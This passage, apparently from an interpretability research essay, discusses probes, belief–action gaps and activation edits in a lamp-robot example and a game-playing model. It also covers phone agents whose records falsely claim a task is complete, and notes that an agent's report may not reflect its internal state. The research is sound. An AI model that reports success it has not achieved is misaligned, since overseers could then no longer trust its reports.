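Here E is the average over the estimated belief. Suppose the lamp robot gives a probability of 0.8 to the switch being in the left room and 0.2 to the right room, and reaching the switch is worth 1. Going left is worth 0.8 on average and going right 0.2, so a robot that goes right has a gap of 0.6. If it knew where the switch was, it could get 1, so knowing the location would be worth another 0.2. The expected loss from going right is therefore 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

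The researchers compared moves that they forced the model to make immediately with moves it made after reasoning in writing.

| Average over 3,194 moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The gap shrank even though the probes' estimates of the state became less certain. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its estimated beliefs without making those beliefs more certain. But the gap also depends on the values inferred for the model, which the researchers fitted separately for each condition. These values predicted the model's moves in new states only 29.2% of the time before reasoning, barely better than guessing among four directions, and 45.2% of the time afterwards. So the gap may have shrunk partly because the estimates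 of what the model valued improved.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's next move. They added a sentence to its reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. Editing its activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations over up to 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

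A probe could tell fairly well from these activations how settled the model was on a move, so this is a clear case of information that can be read but is difficult to use to control the model. The result is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use its beliefs, because the edits targeted its choice of move, not its estimate of where it was. Okcu and colleagues also caution that failed edits don't prove that a model doesn't use the information.

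### From a readable trace to a belief

A readable trace is a belief that the goal is met only if it is about the goal, responds to evidence and guides what the agent does next. To test this in the lamp robot, a researcher would record its activations just before it stops, in many runs of the same task. In some runs, the lamp should be on even though the robot never pressed the switch, and in others it should be off after a press that usually works. A probe that tracked the lamp in all these cases could not simply be detecting the robot's task or whether it has moved its arm.

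The researcher would then change the evidence about the lamp and, separately, edit the trace towards "off", to see whether the robot's actions and report change to match. Random edits of the same size should have no such effect. If the edit towards "off" had no effect, the result would be hard to interpret, because the researcher might have missed the part of the trace that matters.

The phone probes in *Claim Laundering* come closest to meeting these conditions. They can distinguish success from failure even when the task and the claim in the record are the same, which suggests that the networks represent something about the goal condition. Before further training, the models' decisions hardly depended on this representation, though it can evidently influence them. In a small test with constructed examples, shifting the activations directly raised accuracy on false claims of completion from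 48% to 70%, while a decision based on the probe reached 89%.

After the training on phone screens, the model's decision to stop did depend on whether the screen showed success. In those apps, the model had much closer to a belief-like confirmation, although it was still wrong after nearly half of the failed steps that came with a claim of success. So if training makes an agent's choices depend on a trace, the trace can become a belief in this sense without becoming easier to read.

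Even then, the agent's report might not reflect the belief. In a phone agent of this kind, one model writes the record and another decides when to stop. The first model could already have written that the task is complete while the second correctly registers that the Wi-Fi is off and keeps the agent working. A reader of that note would learn nothing about the state that kept the agent working.
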